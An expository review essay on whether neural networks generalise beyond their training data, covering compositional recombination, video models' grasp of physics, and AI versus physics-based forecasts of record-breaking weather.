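Lake and Baroni suggested in their first paper that a network might learn to look for general rules if it trained on many small problems with similar rules. Six years later they reported success with this idea, which they called *meta-learning for compositionality*. In ordinary training each word has one fixed meaning, but here the meanings changed from one problem to the next, so memorising them was useless. For each problem the network received a few examples and then had to interpret new combinations of the same words. ICREA's *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?* gives Baroni's example of a network that knows "twice" and, when it meets the new verb "to tiktok", can immediately understand "to tiktok twice".

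*Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023) argues that its network answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because the network had a standard design and became systematic through training. New York University's announcement, by Devitt, reported that the network did as well as people on the same problems and sometimes better, while GPT-4 had difficulty with them. That comparison dates from 2023 and doesn't show how later language models would perform.

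The result refutes the claim that a neural network cannot be systematic, but it does not show that a network will become systematic by itself, because the researchers chose training problems that they knew recombination would solve. They supplied the inductive bias through the training data instead of the network's design. Pretraining could do something similar if ordinary text contained enough cases where only recombination worked.

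The order of examples can matter too. *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning* (2025) used calculations with one operation inside another. One group of networks saw examples of each operation separately before the combined calculation, while a second group saw only combined examples. The first group did better on unseen combinations. The researchers could also read the number that defined one of the operations from the first group's internal activity, but not from the second's, which suggests that the first group represented the parts of the calculation separately.

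### More pictures or more combinations?

Collecting more data is the usual way to improve a model. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated two ways of doing this: adding more pictures of the same combinations and adding new combinations.

A network might be trained on pictures of three shapes in three colours but see only six of the nine combinations, with each shape in two colours. Networks trained this way were almost perfect on new pictures of combinations they had seen, but often failed on combinations they had not seen. With coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78 per cent. The drop was much smaller for some properties, such as orientation in one set of shapes, where accuracy fell by only 3 per cent.

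Uselis and colleagues gave networks up to four times as many pictures without adding new combinations of properties. Accuracy was still 60 to 80 per cent lower on unseen combinations. They conclude that the quantity of data does little by itself. However, in this test each value of one property appeared with only one value of the other. If every square is red, more pictures of red squares cannot teach a network to tell shape from colour. The test does not show how far extra pictures would help once each shape appears in several colours.

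Adding combinations had a much larger effect:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy on the others |
| --- | --- |
| Below about 10% | No better than guessing |
| 25–75% | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | Above 90% on most datasets |

These scores are on the high side, because the researchers tested each network at several points in training and kept the version that did best on the unseen combinations. The top row of the range also requires training on most of the possible combinations. With ten shapes and ten colours, a network would need more than 75 of the 100. Web collections fall far short of this coverage. Even LAION-400M has few or no examples of ordinary pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple".

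The researchers also examined how the networks described the pictures internally. In networks trained on most of the combinations, the list of numbers for a red square was close to the sum of one list for "red" and another for "square":

u(red square) ≈ u(red) + u(square)

When this holds exactly, a learner can work out a combination it has never seen:

u(blue square) = u(red square) + u(blue circle) − u(red circle)

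Uselis and colleagues prove that, if the lists add up in this way and are sufficiently independent, seeing each shape and each colour in two combinations is enough. For ten shapes and ten colours, that means 20 combinations instead of more than 75. So most of the data is needed to get the network to describe shape and colour separately, and very little to recombine them afterwards. An inductive bias towards such descriptions could greatly reduce the data needed.

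Pretraining provides some of that bias. The researchers showed CLIP and DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, only two combinations for each value. In every dataset, the best model was more than 90 per cent accurate on at least one property. CLIP was better with colour and DINOv2 with shape. Both still improved when the researchers added combinations.

### How scale can help

Redhardt and colleagues largely agree with Uselis and colleagues about data, although their conclusions seem opposite. Redhardt and colleagues found that simply increasing the amount of data and the size of the network leads to recombination, but they increased the data by adding tasks with new combinations of modules, which Uselis and colleagues would count as more variety.

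Redhardt and colleagues also explain why the training data need not include every combination. There are 560 ways to choose three modules from 16 and 4,960 ways to choose three from 32, so a network that memorised every combination would need about nine times the capacity when the number of modules doubled. The researchers prove that if a network treats the modules separately, the number of units it needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Recombining therefore becomes far simpler than memorising as the number of modules grows. In the experiments, the number of training tasks the network needed also grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, and larger networks did better as long as the training data were varied enough.

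The proof shows that a suitable network exists, but not that gradient descent will find it. Besides including every module, training has to include some tasks that link separate groups of modules. If modules A and B appear only with each other, and C and D only with each other, several rules fit the training data but disagree about A combined with C.

The network in these experiments received a description of which modules to combine, which made the task easier in one respect than recognising pictures. An image network has to find the shape and colour in the pixels by itself. This may be why Uselis and colleagues' networks needed such a large share of the combinations.

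Redhardt and colleagues looked for the same pattern in practical systems by asking four image generators for unusual scenes, such as a panda in a Hawaiian shirt with melons for eyes. The generators succeeded more often on the kinds of scene whose parts a simple classifier could identify from the generators' internal activity. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish whether separate descriptions of the parts cause the success.

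In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), simulated robots practised a third of the commands they could form from a set vocabulary and then tried the rest. They succeeded on 85.1 per cent of the untrained commands when the vocabulary had six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, but on 29 per cent when it had four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns. The smaller vocabulary was less varied, but it also cut the number of practised commands from 60 to 16, and either change could explain the drop.

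### Same or different?

An abstract relation such as "same" is more demanding than recombination because it applies to any pair of things, including things the learner has never seen. Making a model larger may not help as much with such relations. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) found that as small transformers grew, they improved steadily at recombination but not at analogy, which means carrying a relation over from one set of things to another. Networks with an internal width of 64 numbers almost never learned analogy, those with 128 or 256 learned it more often, and at 512 it became harder to learn again. These were very small models, so the result may not extend to large ones.

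The best-known visual test uses pairs of irregular outlines on a white background. A pair is "same" if the shapes match in form, size and orientation. Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?* describes several studies of how neural networks handle this test. In 2018 Matthew Ricci, Junkyung Kim and Thomas Serre found that a convolutional network could reach 75 per cent accuracy on new pairs, but accuracy fell steadily as they made the shapes larger or moved them further apart. Christina Funke and Judy Borowski later raised accuracy above 90 per cent by using 50 layers instead of six, though only on pictures of the original kind. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers then found that small changes, such as drawing the outlines two pixels thick instead of one, often reduced accuracy from nearly perfect to barely above chance.

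The networks had presumably learned a shortcut, something about how matching outlines look in that style. It is not obvious what they lacked. Chaz Firestone, who studies visual cognition, pointed out that ducklings and bees can tell same from different, so the ability needs neither language nor a large brain. Puebla thought that convolutional networks were very unlikely to learn the relation without some addition. Funke and the DeepMind researcher Adam Santoro replied that failures so far do not prove that they can't learn it.

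Even if Puebla is right, what is added need not be knowledge about the world. A network could turn each shape into a list of numbers and subtract one list from the other. Identical shapes would always give zero, whether they were triangles or unfamiliar blobs. This is the kind of operation over variables that Marcus had in mind, and it involves no expectations about objects or space.

All the networks in these studies were convolutional and date from 2021 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about current models. Transformers contain a similar operation. When a vision transformer relates two patches of a picture, it multiplies lists of numbers derived from them, and with suitable weights the result is larger when the patches are more alike. That makes sameness easier to compute, but a model still has to learn those weights and learn to compare whole shapes. Results on ARC puzzles,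 many of which depend on relations between shapes, give more recent evidence of whether models learn this.

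## Do video models learn the laws of physics by watching?

The models discussed so far learned mostly from still pictures and text. Video also shows how events unfold, such as a cup sliding off a table and falling. If a network could learn physics from such recordings, nobody would need to build in an expectation that unsupported things fall. Generated videos now often look real but can still show impossible events, so researchers have had to devise tests of whether they follow physical laws.

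### What frame prediction requires

Many video generators are *diffusion models*. In training, the program keeps the first frame or frames of a real clip and adds random noise to the rest. The network estimates the noise, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to reduce the error. To make a new video, the program starts with pure noise for the later frames, and the network removes it in several steps. The result should be a likely continuation of the opening frames.

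The frames come from a physical scene whose state z changes according to some law F. If δ is the time between frames and R is whatever turns the state into a picture, then

zₜ₊₁ ≈ zₜ + δ · F(zₜ) and Iₜ = R(zₜ)

For a ball rolling at constant speed, z is its position and velocity. Under F, the position changes at the rate given by the velocity, and the velocity stays constant. The network receives only the pictures I, not z or F.

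*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the arguments about whether watching videos is enough to learn physics. Supporters argue that a model can't continue a video correctly without learning how things move and fall, and that language models learned grammar in a similar way, by predicting text. Sceptics reply that a model that only watches has trouble telling causes from coincidences, because it can't push a toy and see what changes, as a child can. It may also be able to make convincing videos just by reproducing common patterns.

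A simple calculation supports the sceptics' point that accurate prediction inside the training range is poor evidence that a model has learned the law. Suppose the training clips show balls at 1,001 evenly spaced speeds from 1 to 4, each 0.003 apart. A program that contained no law could find the clip with the closest speed and copy it. For any new speed between 1 and 4, it would be wrong by at most 0.0015. For a ball with a speed of 6, the closest clip has a speed of 4, so the program would be wrong by 2. Adding more clips between 1 and 4 would shrink the first error but not the second.

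### Balls at familiar and unfamiliar speeds

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested this in a two-dimensional simulation whose laws they knew exactly. Their clips showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball moving sideways as it fell. They trained diffusion models with 22.5 million to 310 million weights, starting from random values, on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips. Each model received three frames, enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest of a 32-frame clip. The researchers then measured how fast the balls moved in the generated frames.

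Within the training range, the error for the ball at constant speed fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 with the largest. The same measurement gave an error of 0.010 on the simulator's own clips, so there was little room left to improve. For speeds and sizes outside the range, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 36 times its error within the range. More data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as its training set grew from 30,000 clips to 3 million.

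The models failed on a simple law, that the distance a ball covers in a given time is proportional to its speed. ReLU networks extrapolate linearly, but this helps with such a law only if the network receives the speed as a number. These models received pictures, and the colour of a pixel does not change linearly as a ball gets faster.

Kang and colleagues also tested recombination in a more crowded world with eight types of object, such as bars, jars and standing sticks. Each scene contained a red ball and four of the eight types, which gives 70 possible combinations. They held back ten combinations for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

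| Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

Model size also mattered. A smaller model trained on all 60 combinations made implausible videos of new combinations 24 per cent of the time. Each combination came with 100,000 clips, so adding combinations also added data. But a model trained on only six combinations already handled those six well, which suggests that variety, rather than more data, made most of the difference. Uselis and colleagues found much the same with still pictures.

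The contrast between success at recombination and failure at extrapolation is partly due to the scoring. A program measured the speeds in the first experiment, but people judged the second, and a ball moving at slightly the wrong speed could still look plausible to them.

The models could also fill gaps in their training data if the gaps were small. When Kang and colleagues trained a model only on very slow and very fast balls, it tended to speed up or slow down medium-speed balls to match one of the two groups. When the gap was narrower, or the training data included a few medium speeds, the model mostly kept the balls at the right speed. In the collision experiments, it did well on pairs of speeds surrounded by training examples and badly on pairs beyond them.

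### Copying the nearest case

These results fit a model that copies similar training cases, and Kang and colleagues tested that explanation. They trained one model on clips of fast balls moving only from left to right, and another on the same clips plus mirror images, where the balls moved from right to left. Then they gave both models opening frames that showed slow balls moving to the right. The first model made the balls too fast. The second sometimes made a ball turn round as soon as the given frames ended, which breaks the law that a moving object keeps going unless something acts on it.

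The researchers suggest that the model matched the slow ball to one of the mirrored clips. If so, it must have relied more on some other resemblance between the pictures than on velocity. The training speeds started at 2.5, so the velocity of a ball moving right at 1 differs by 1.5 from that of the slowest ball moving right and by 3.5 from that of the slowest ball moving left.

To find out which resemblances count, Kang and colleagues set pairs of properties against each other. In one experiment, every ball in training was red and every square was blue. When the model received the opening frames of a blue ball, it turned the ball into a blue square, and it turned red squares into red balls. It did this in all 1,400 test cases. Similar experiments with the other pairs gave a consistent order:

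colour > size > velocity > shape

When two properties pointed to different training clips, the model kept the one further to the left and changed the other. The researchers think this may be why video generators often fail to preserve an object's shape.

Like the photographs of cows on grass, the training clips fit two rules, "red things are round" and "things keep their shape". No object in any clip changed shape, so the data supported the second rule just as well as the first, and most people would follow the second without noticing the first. A built-in expectation that objects hold together, like the one Spelke attributes to infants, would have favoured the right rule. But the experiment made the colour rule an unusually easy shortcut, because each shape came in only one colour, and a single red square in training would have contradicted it.

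### Realistic videos of impossible events

Commercial video generators train on far more varied data than videos of coloured balls. Motamed and colleagues tested eight versions of such models with *Physics-IQ*, a benchmark based on 66 filmed events. In one, dominoes topple towards a rubber duck that interrupts the row. Each model received either a single frame or up to three seconds of video, and generated the next five seconds. The score measured how closely the generated video matched the real recording in where, when and how much things moved. The researchers filmed every event twice and scaled the scores so that one real recording compared with the other would get 100.

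The best model, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored only 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. When another AI model was shown a real video and one of Sora's, it correctly picked the generated one only 55.6 per cent of the time. In one video by Runway Gen 3, somebody lowers a burning match into water and a lit candle appears from nowhere.

Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores, but with eight models, only a very strong correlation would have been significant. They also point out that Sora often cut to another camera angle, which lowered its score even though a cut is not a physics error. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

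Other benchmarks test for particular errors. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a video one point for each of five laws it obeys, including gravity and the rule that objects do not pass through each other. But all these benchmarks score each video separately, so they can miss a model that produces the same plausible video whatever the first frame shows.

### Pairs of frames with opposite outcomes

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, designed a benchmark to detect such models. It uses pairs of nearly identical first frames that should lead to opposite outcomes. For example, a box sticking out over the edge of a table should stay put in one frame but fall in the other, where it is a few millimetres further out. A model receives each frame with a neutral description and generates a video. Two other AI models judge what happens in the video, regardless of how realistic it looks. A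 pair counts as solved only if both judges find the correct outcome in both videos.

Luo and colleagues tested 11 video models on 150 simulated pairs and 150 pairs of real scenes. No model solved more than 5.3 per cent of the simulated pairs, or eight of them. On real scenes the best model, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 31.3 per cent, or 47 pairs. Guessing would solve 25 per cent on average. The margin of error with 150 pairs is about seven percentage points, so even the best model was not clearly better than guessing. ("Real" is a loose label, because only 59 of the 300 frames came from filmed events. The others were edited photographs or staged synthetic images.)

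A model can score below 25 per cent by showing the same outcome for both frames, since one of the two videos must then be wrong. If s is the share of pairs for which a model shows the same outcome twice, and r is the share of the remaining pairs that it gets the right way round, then

pairs solved = (1 − s) × r

Tossing a coin for each frame would give different outcomes in half the pairs and get half of those right, so it would solve a quarter of all pairs. Across all the models, both frames led to the same outcome in 89 per cent of the simulated pairs that the judges could read clearly. If the models had guessed on the other 11 per cent, they would have solved 5.5 per cent of the clear pairs. Unclear videos also counted as wrong, which lowered the scores further.

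A model that always shows the box falling gets half the frames right, as random guessing would, but solves none of the pairs. It can therefore score below chance without consistently predicting the opposite of what would happen. The low scores show that the outcome in the video hardly depended on where the box was.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the models fail because a few millimetres are too hard to see. They moved objects in 30 small steps from one side of the tipping point to the other. Even at the ends of this range, where the answer should have been easy, the three video models they tried showed the event about as often on one side as on the other. In another experiment, they shifted an object by equal steps, only one of which changed the true outcome. In all 11 models, the generated outcome changed about as often after the other steps as after that one.

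The first frame did contain the answer. Gemini 4 Argon, a model that answers questions about pictures in words, solved 87.3 per cent of the real pairs. When it first wrote short programs to measure distances in the image, it solved 93.3 per cent, and it was right about more than 99 per cent of the frames in the 30-step experiment. Gemini 4 Argon is also a trained network, so the experiment does not show that reading such scenes requires innate knowledge.

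Luo and colleagues also tried telling the video models the correct outcome. The best model solved 73.7 per cent of all the pairs, up from 18.3 per cent. It could usually draw a falling box when told that the box would fall, but could not predict the fall from the picture alone. A model may therefore have learned how unsupported objects behave and still fail because it does not recognise that a particular box is unsupported.

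### A model that registers impossible events

V-JEPA, a video model from Meta, predicts lists of numbers that represent video instead of generating pictures. One part of the model turns a clip into these lists, and another part predicts the lists for hidden sections of the clip. Training reduces the distance between the predicted lists and the real ones. Because the model doesn't have to predict every pixel, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

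*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* tested V-JEPA with a method borrowed from experiments that measure how long infants look at events. The model received two matched videos, one of which showed something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. The researchers measured how far the later frames differed from the model's prediction. The model's answer counted as correct if this difference was larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

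V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on one benchmark, 66 per cent on a second and 62 per cent on a third. Networks with the same design but random weights scored close to chance, so the ability came from training, not from the design alone. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70 per cent on every property tested in the first benchmark, although it repeated those hours until it had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video.

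The researchers conclude that a system does not need hardwired core knowledge to acquire intuitive physics. This is convincing for object permanence, on which V-JEPA beat untrained networks in all three benchmarks, but not for solidity, the rule that one solid thing cannot pass through another, which is also on Spelke's list. V-JEPA did not beat the untrained networks by a statistically significant margin on solidity or collisions. The researchers suggest that its training videos may contain too few such interactions, and that it may process too few frames per second to follow them.

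The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers used whichever length of opening clip gave the best result for each property. They did this for every model, so it should not have favoured V-JEPA. Two of the other models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a model that predicts pixels, did barely better than untrained networks.

Detecting an impossible event is easier than predicting what will happen. If a ball vanishes, a rough prediction that there will still be a ball somewhere is enough to show that something is wrong. In the Flip Test, by contrast, a model had to settle on one of two outcomes that both looked normal.

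### What Veo 3 could do when asked

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, make a broader claim for Google's video generator Veo 3. They gave it a picture and a written instruction for each of 62 tasks, without training it for any of them. Veo 3 could show some objects floating, air resistance slowing a falling object, and things being taken off a pile in an order that kept the rest standing. It also solved 78 per cent of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Veo 2, which Google had released a few months earlier.

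The physics results are examples rather than measurements. For each task, the researchers made 12 videos and took any success as a sign that the model had the ability, though they distinguish this from doing the task reliably. This standard is easy to meet, since a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 72 per cent chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. Burning paper and floating objects are also common subjects of online videos, so Veo 3 may well have trained on similar scenes.

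The written instruction also makes it harder to tell what a video model has learned about physics. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a generated apple falls, the model may have predicted the fall or may have just followed the text. A language model also rewrites Veo 3's instructions. Wiedemer and colleagues found that a language model could not reliably solve the mazes and two other tasks from the picture alone, but none of these tasks tested physics.

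### A lamp in an earthquake

The strongest evidence that video models can learn a physical law comes from a study of lamps swinging in simulated earthquakes. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took six video generators pretrained on large video collections and fine-tuned them on 5,206 clips of a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling. Each model received a record of the ceiling's motion and had to generate the lamp's motion. The loss measured only how well the generated video matched the training clip and contained no equation of motion. Before fine-tuning, none of the six models could produce a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

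All six learned that the lamp swings most strongly when the ceiling shakes at the lamp's natural rate. Five also kept the lamp on the arc that a rigid rod allows. The most demanding test concerned the time T that a pendulum takes to swing out and back. Textbooks often treat it as constant, but it grows slightly with the widest angle θ:

T ≈ T₀ · (1 + θ²/16)

Here T₀ is the time for very small swings and θ is in radians. Under the full formula, a swing of 60 degrees takes 7.1 per cent longer than one of 10 degrees. The training clips contained very little evidence of this, since only about 1 per cent of their two-second sections included a swing beyond 45 degrees.

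When given a two-second clip of a real swing, five of the six models reproduced the increase in swing time with width. They could have done this by continuing the clip's rhythm, so Li and colleagues replaced the clip with an artificial swing whose timing did not depend on its width. Most of the increase remained, so the models were not just repeating the rhythm.

The models did much worse when given a single frame. Hunyuan left the lamp hanging motionless at 60 degrees, although it produced a good swing when given two seconds of motion. Wan was the only model that reproduced the slower timing of wide swings from one frame, and it did so in three of four runs. A single frame shows where a lamp is but not how fast it is moving, so the model has to infer that the lamp starts from rest.

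Li and colleagues also found evidence that Wan was not just copying the nearest lamp in its training clips. Those clips showed lamps with effective lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres. The tests used lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, which differ from the nearest training length by 14 to 17 per cent. The length implied by the timing of Wan's swings was typically within 6.3 per cent of the true length.

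Pretraining may explain why this seems to contradict Kang and colleagues. Li and colleagues also trained two networks on the lamp clips from random weights, as Kang and colleagues had done with videos of balls. Given two seconds of motion, both networks learned that wide swings take longer and matched ordinary test clips more closely than Wan did. But when lamp lengths were beyond the training range, their swings followed the length in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, while Wan's did so in all 36. When a scene contained three hanging objects, the two networks merged them into one in the middle, where the lamp had been in every training clip.

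Pretraining also makes the result harder to interpret. The earlier video collections may have included hanging objects of many lengths. If so, a lamp of 1.76 metres was outside the range of the lamp clips but within the range of the model's full training data. The study does show that a network can learn a fairly subtle regularity from pictures alone, without anyone building in the equation.

Sudden events were harder. When Li and colleagues trained Wan on videos of a block that rocks and strikes the floor, each impact in the model's output slowed the block by less than a third of the correct amount. V-JEPA was also weak on collisions, but Kang and colleagues' models handled them well within the training range, where every clip in the collision set contained one. Video models may therefore be able to learn impacts, but struggle with them because they are brief and take up little of most training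 videos.

### Why the tests disagree

The Flip Test and the lamp study reach nearly opposite conclusions, even though both tested Wan, Hunyuan and Cosmos3-Nano. In the Flip Test, these models had only their general training and received one frame. In the lamp study, they had extra training on a single kind of scene and did best after receiving two seconds of motion. The criteria for success also differ.

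| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kang and colleagues, out of range | Three frames of moving balls | Correct speeds |
| Flip Test | One frame and a neutral description | The correct outcome for both frames |
| V-JEPA | Two complete videos | A larger prediction error for the impossible one |
| Veo 3 | One frame and an instruction | At least one good video in 12 |
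| Lamp study, wide swings | One frame or two seconds of motion | Timing closer to a real pendulum's than to a simplified one's |

These differences could account for much of the disagreement. To continue a swing already under way, a model needs a rule for how the swing develops, but to predict whether a box will fall, it must first work out from a still picture how the box is supported. The Flip Test suggests that most video models go wrong at this step. Researchers could check this by giving the models extra training on boxes near table edges and repeating the test. If the models still showed the same outcome for both frames, a lack of relevant training would no longer be a good explanation for the failure.

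There is some evidence that extra training helps. *PISA Experiments* (2025) trained video generators on simulated clips of falling objects, which made them better at predicting both simulated and real falls, though the improvement was larger in simulation. But several models in the Flip Test had been developed for robotics or physical prediction, and they did no better than good general-purpose generators.

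*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current generators reproduce patterns that usually accompany physical laws but are not constrained by the laws themselves. It suggests building physical knowledge into the models as one remedy. Luo and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that equations alone would help with the boxes. After Gemini 4 Argon had measured a scene, the researchers also had it run the measurements through a physics simulator, which changed only 4 of 761 predictions. Once the model had measured how far the box stuck out, it hardly needed the simulator to predict whether the box would fall.

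## Do built-in physical laws help when the weather breaks records?

A physics simulator hardly improved predictions about boxes on tables. The atmosphere is far more complicated, and as the climate warms, it keeps producing weather more extreme than any on record. Forecasters can already compare models that solve physical equations with models that learn from past weather.

### Two ways to forecast the weather

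A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity for each cell. It uses the laws of motion and heat to work out how fast each value is changing, calculates the values a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the day of the forecast. Individual clouds are too small for the grid, so designers add approximate formulas for their effects. The leading example is the Integrated Forecasting System of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Its high-resolution version, HRES, produces a single forecast, while its ensemble produces 50 from slightly different starting conditions.

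A learned weather model, such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast, is a neural network that takes in the state of the whole atmosphere and predicts the state some hours later. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the next input. It trains on several decades of past weather and has no built-in equations of motion.

Learned weather models still depend on physics. Most train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which combines observations with a physics-based model. Physics-based models also generally supply the starting conditions for learned forecasts, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out. Comparing the two kinds of model therefore means comparing one that applies physical laws at every step with one that learns from data those laws helped to produce.

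### A quarter of a million records

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. For each calendar month and each land grid cell outside Antarctica, it takes the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. It counts any 2020 value beyond these limits as a record.

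There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The totals are large because each cell is counted separately, twice a day, so a single heatwave can produce thousands of records. Even so, only about one in 1,100 land temperatures was a heat record.

Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

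Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Their forecasts behaved as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, whereas simple ReLU networks continue in a straight line beyond their data. Physical equations have no such cap because they apply equally above and below an old record.

### Did the test favour HRES?

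Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell can be misleading. A forecaster who predicted a record every day would look excellent, because the false alarms would all fall on days the test leaves out. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ran another comparison using only cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational data predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors. It also did better when they counted both missed records and false alarms.

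Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, revisited the comparison on a coarser grid and found that the result for temperature depends on which data are used to score the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues had scored the standard learned models against ERA5, but HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. This is common practice, but the two datasets often disagree about where and when a record was broken. The table shows typical errors in two-day forecasts of the 2020 records found in ERA5, with every model scored against the same data.

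| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against operational analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against operational analysis (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, the learned models score better than HRES when judged against ERA5, which they were trained on, but HRES scores better when judged against its own system's analysis. This also weakens Zhang and colleagues' control, which used the operational analysis.

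HRES did better on wind records whether judged against ERA5 or the operational analysis, but the forecaster's dilemma may be part of the reason. Two days ahead, HRES forecast 4,438 wind records on this grid, while ERA5 contained 2,676. Only about a quarter of those forecasts were correct by ERA5, and about half by the operational analysis. GraphCast forecast 1,210 wind records, and about 62 per cent were correct by ERA5, but it correctly forecast only half as many records as HRES. When Van Velthoven and colleagues selected cases where HRES and a learned model both forecast a wind record, the learned models were closer to ERA5, and the results against the operational analysis were mixed.

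### Why an average forecast misses records

Training can also make a model miss records. Learned models that issue a single forecast are usually trained to minimise squared error, which they do best by predicting the average of the plausible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees. The best single forecast is then 39. If the record is 39.5, the model does not forecast a record, even though the chance of one is 50 per cent.

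If we look only at days when a record falls, the temperature averages 41 degrees, so the forecast is 2 degrees too low. If we look only at days that beat the record by at least 2 degrees, the forecast is 3 degrees too low. Van Velthoven and colleagues use this kind of argument to show that even an ideal forecast can have errors that grow with the margin by which the record is broken. Growing errors therefore don't prove that a model cannot extrapolate.

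Averaging can explain why learned models forecast too few records, but not why they underestimated the records by more than HRES did. A simulation that picked one of the four temperatures at random would predict a record half the time, but it would still average 39 degrees on the record days, so it would be too low by the same amount on average. For heat and cold, the choice of reference may explain part of this gap between the learned models and HRES, because the operational analysis was slightly less extreme than ERA5 on the records that ERA5 identified.

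One way to allow for averaging is to use the same statistical method to turn each model's single forecast into a range of outcomes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compared HRES with the same three learned models in this way. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the learned forecasts often contained more information about extremes than HRES. But the method fits its correction to the same cases it is scored on, so forecasters might not achieve the same gains on future records.

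### Learned models that forecast a range of outcomes

Newer learned models are *probabilistic*, meaning they produce many different forecasts from which a user can estimate the chance of a record. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reports that Zhang and his colleague Sebastian Engelke suspected these models would have similar trouble with extrapolation. Two studies in October 2026 compared probabilistic models with ECMWF's ensemble, using the weather of 2022.

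Both used the Brier score. If a model assigns probability p to a record being broken, the score is (p − 1)² if the record is broken and p² if it is not, and lower is better. A forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 otherwise, so the score penalises both misses and false alarms.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, tested two Google models, GenCast and FGN (also called WeatherNext 2). Their Brier scores for forecasting record heat over land three days ahead were 21 and 24 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for FGN.

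These figures use the operational analysis, on which Google had fine-tuned both models. When forecasts were compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations instead, FGN's advantage in three-day forecasts shrank from 24 to 10 per cent. Against ERA5, neither side was consistently more accurate. The station results are the most convincing, because neither learned model had trained directly on station measurements. But the study covers only heat in a single year.

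Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four probabilistic learned models against ERA5. All four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records, but results for wind varied between models. The advantage for heat was larger at temperatures further above the old record. In forecasts two days ahead, on a score that combines the chance of a record with its severity, the learned models were 18 to 34 per cent better than the ensemble at the old record and 55 to 62 per cent better at two standard deviations above it.

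This evidence of extrapolation is weaker than it looks, because only 28 cases of heat were that extreme. The physics-based ensemble also forecast such heat about eight times too often, so much of the learned models' advantage came from fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases, FGN's forecasts were about 18 per cent worse than the ensemble's on a score that covers the whole range of outcomes. The evidence for cold is better, because all four models improved on the ensemble in the cases where extreme cold occurred.

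### Training without strong cyclones

A local record also may not be new to a model trained on data from the whole world. London broke its record in July 2022 with temperatures that are common in hotter countries. To test whether a model can predict an event stronger than any similar event in its training data, researchers have to control what those data contain.

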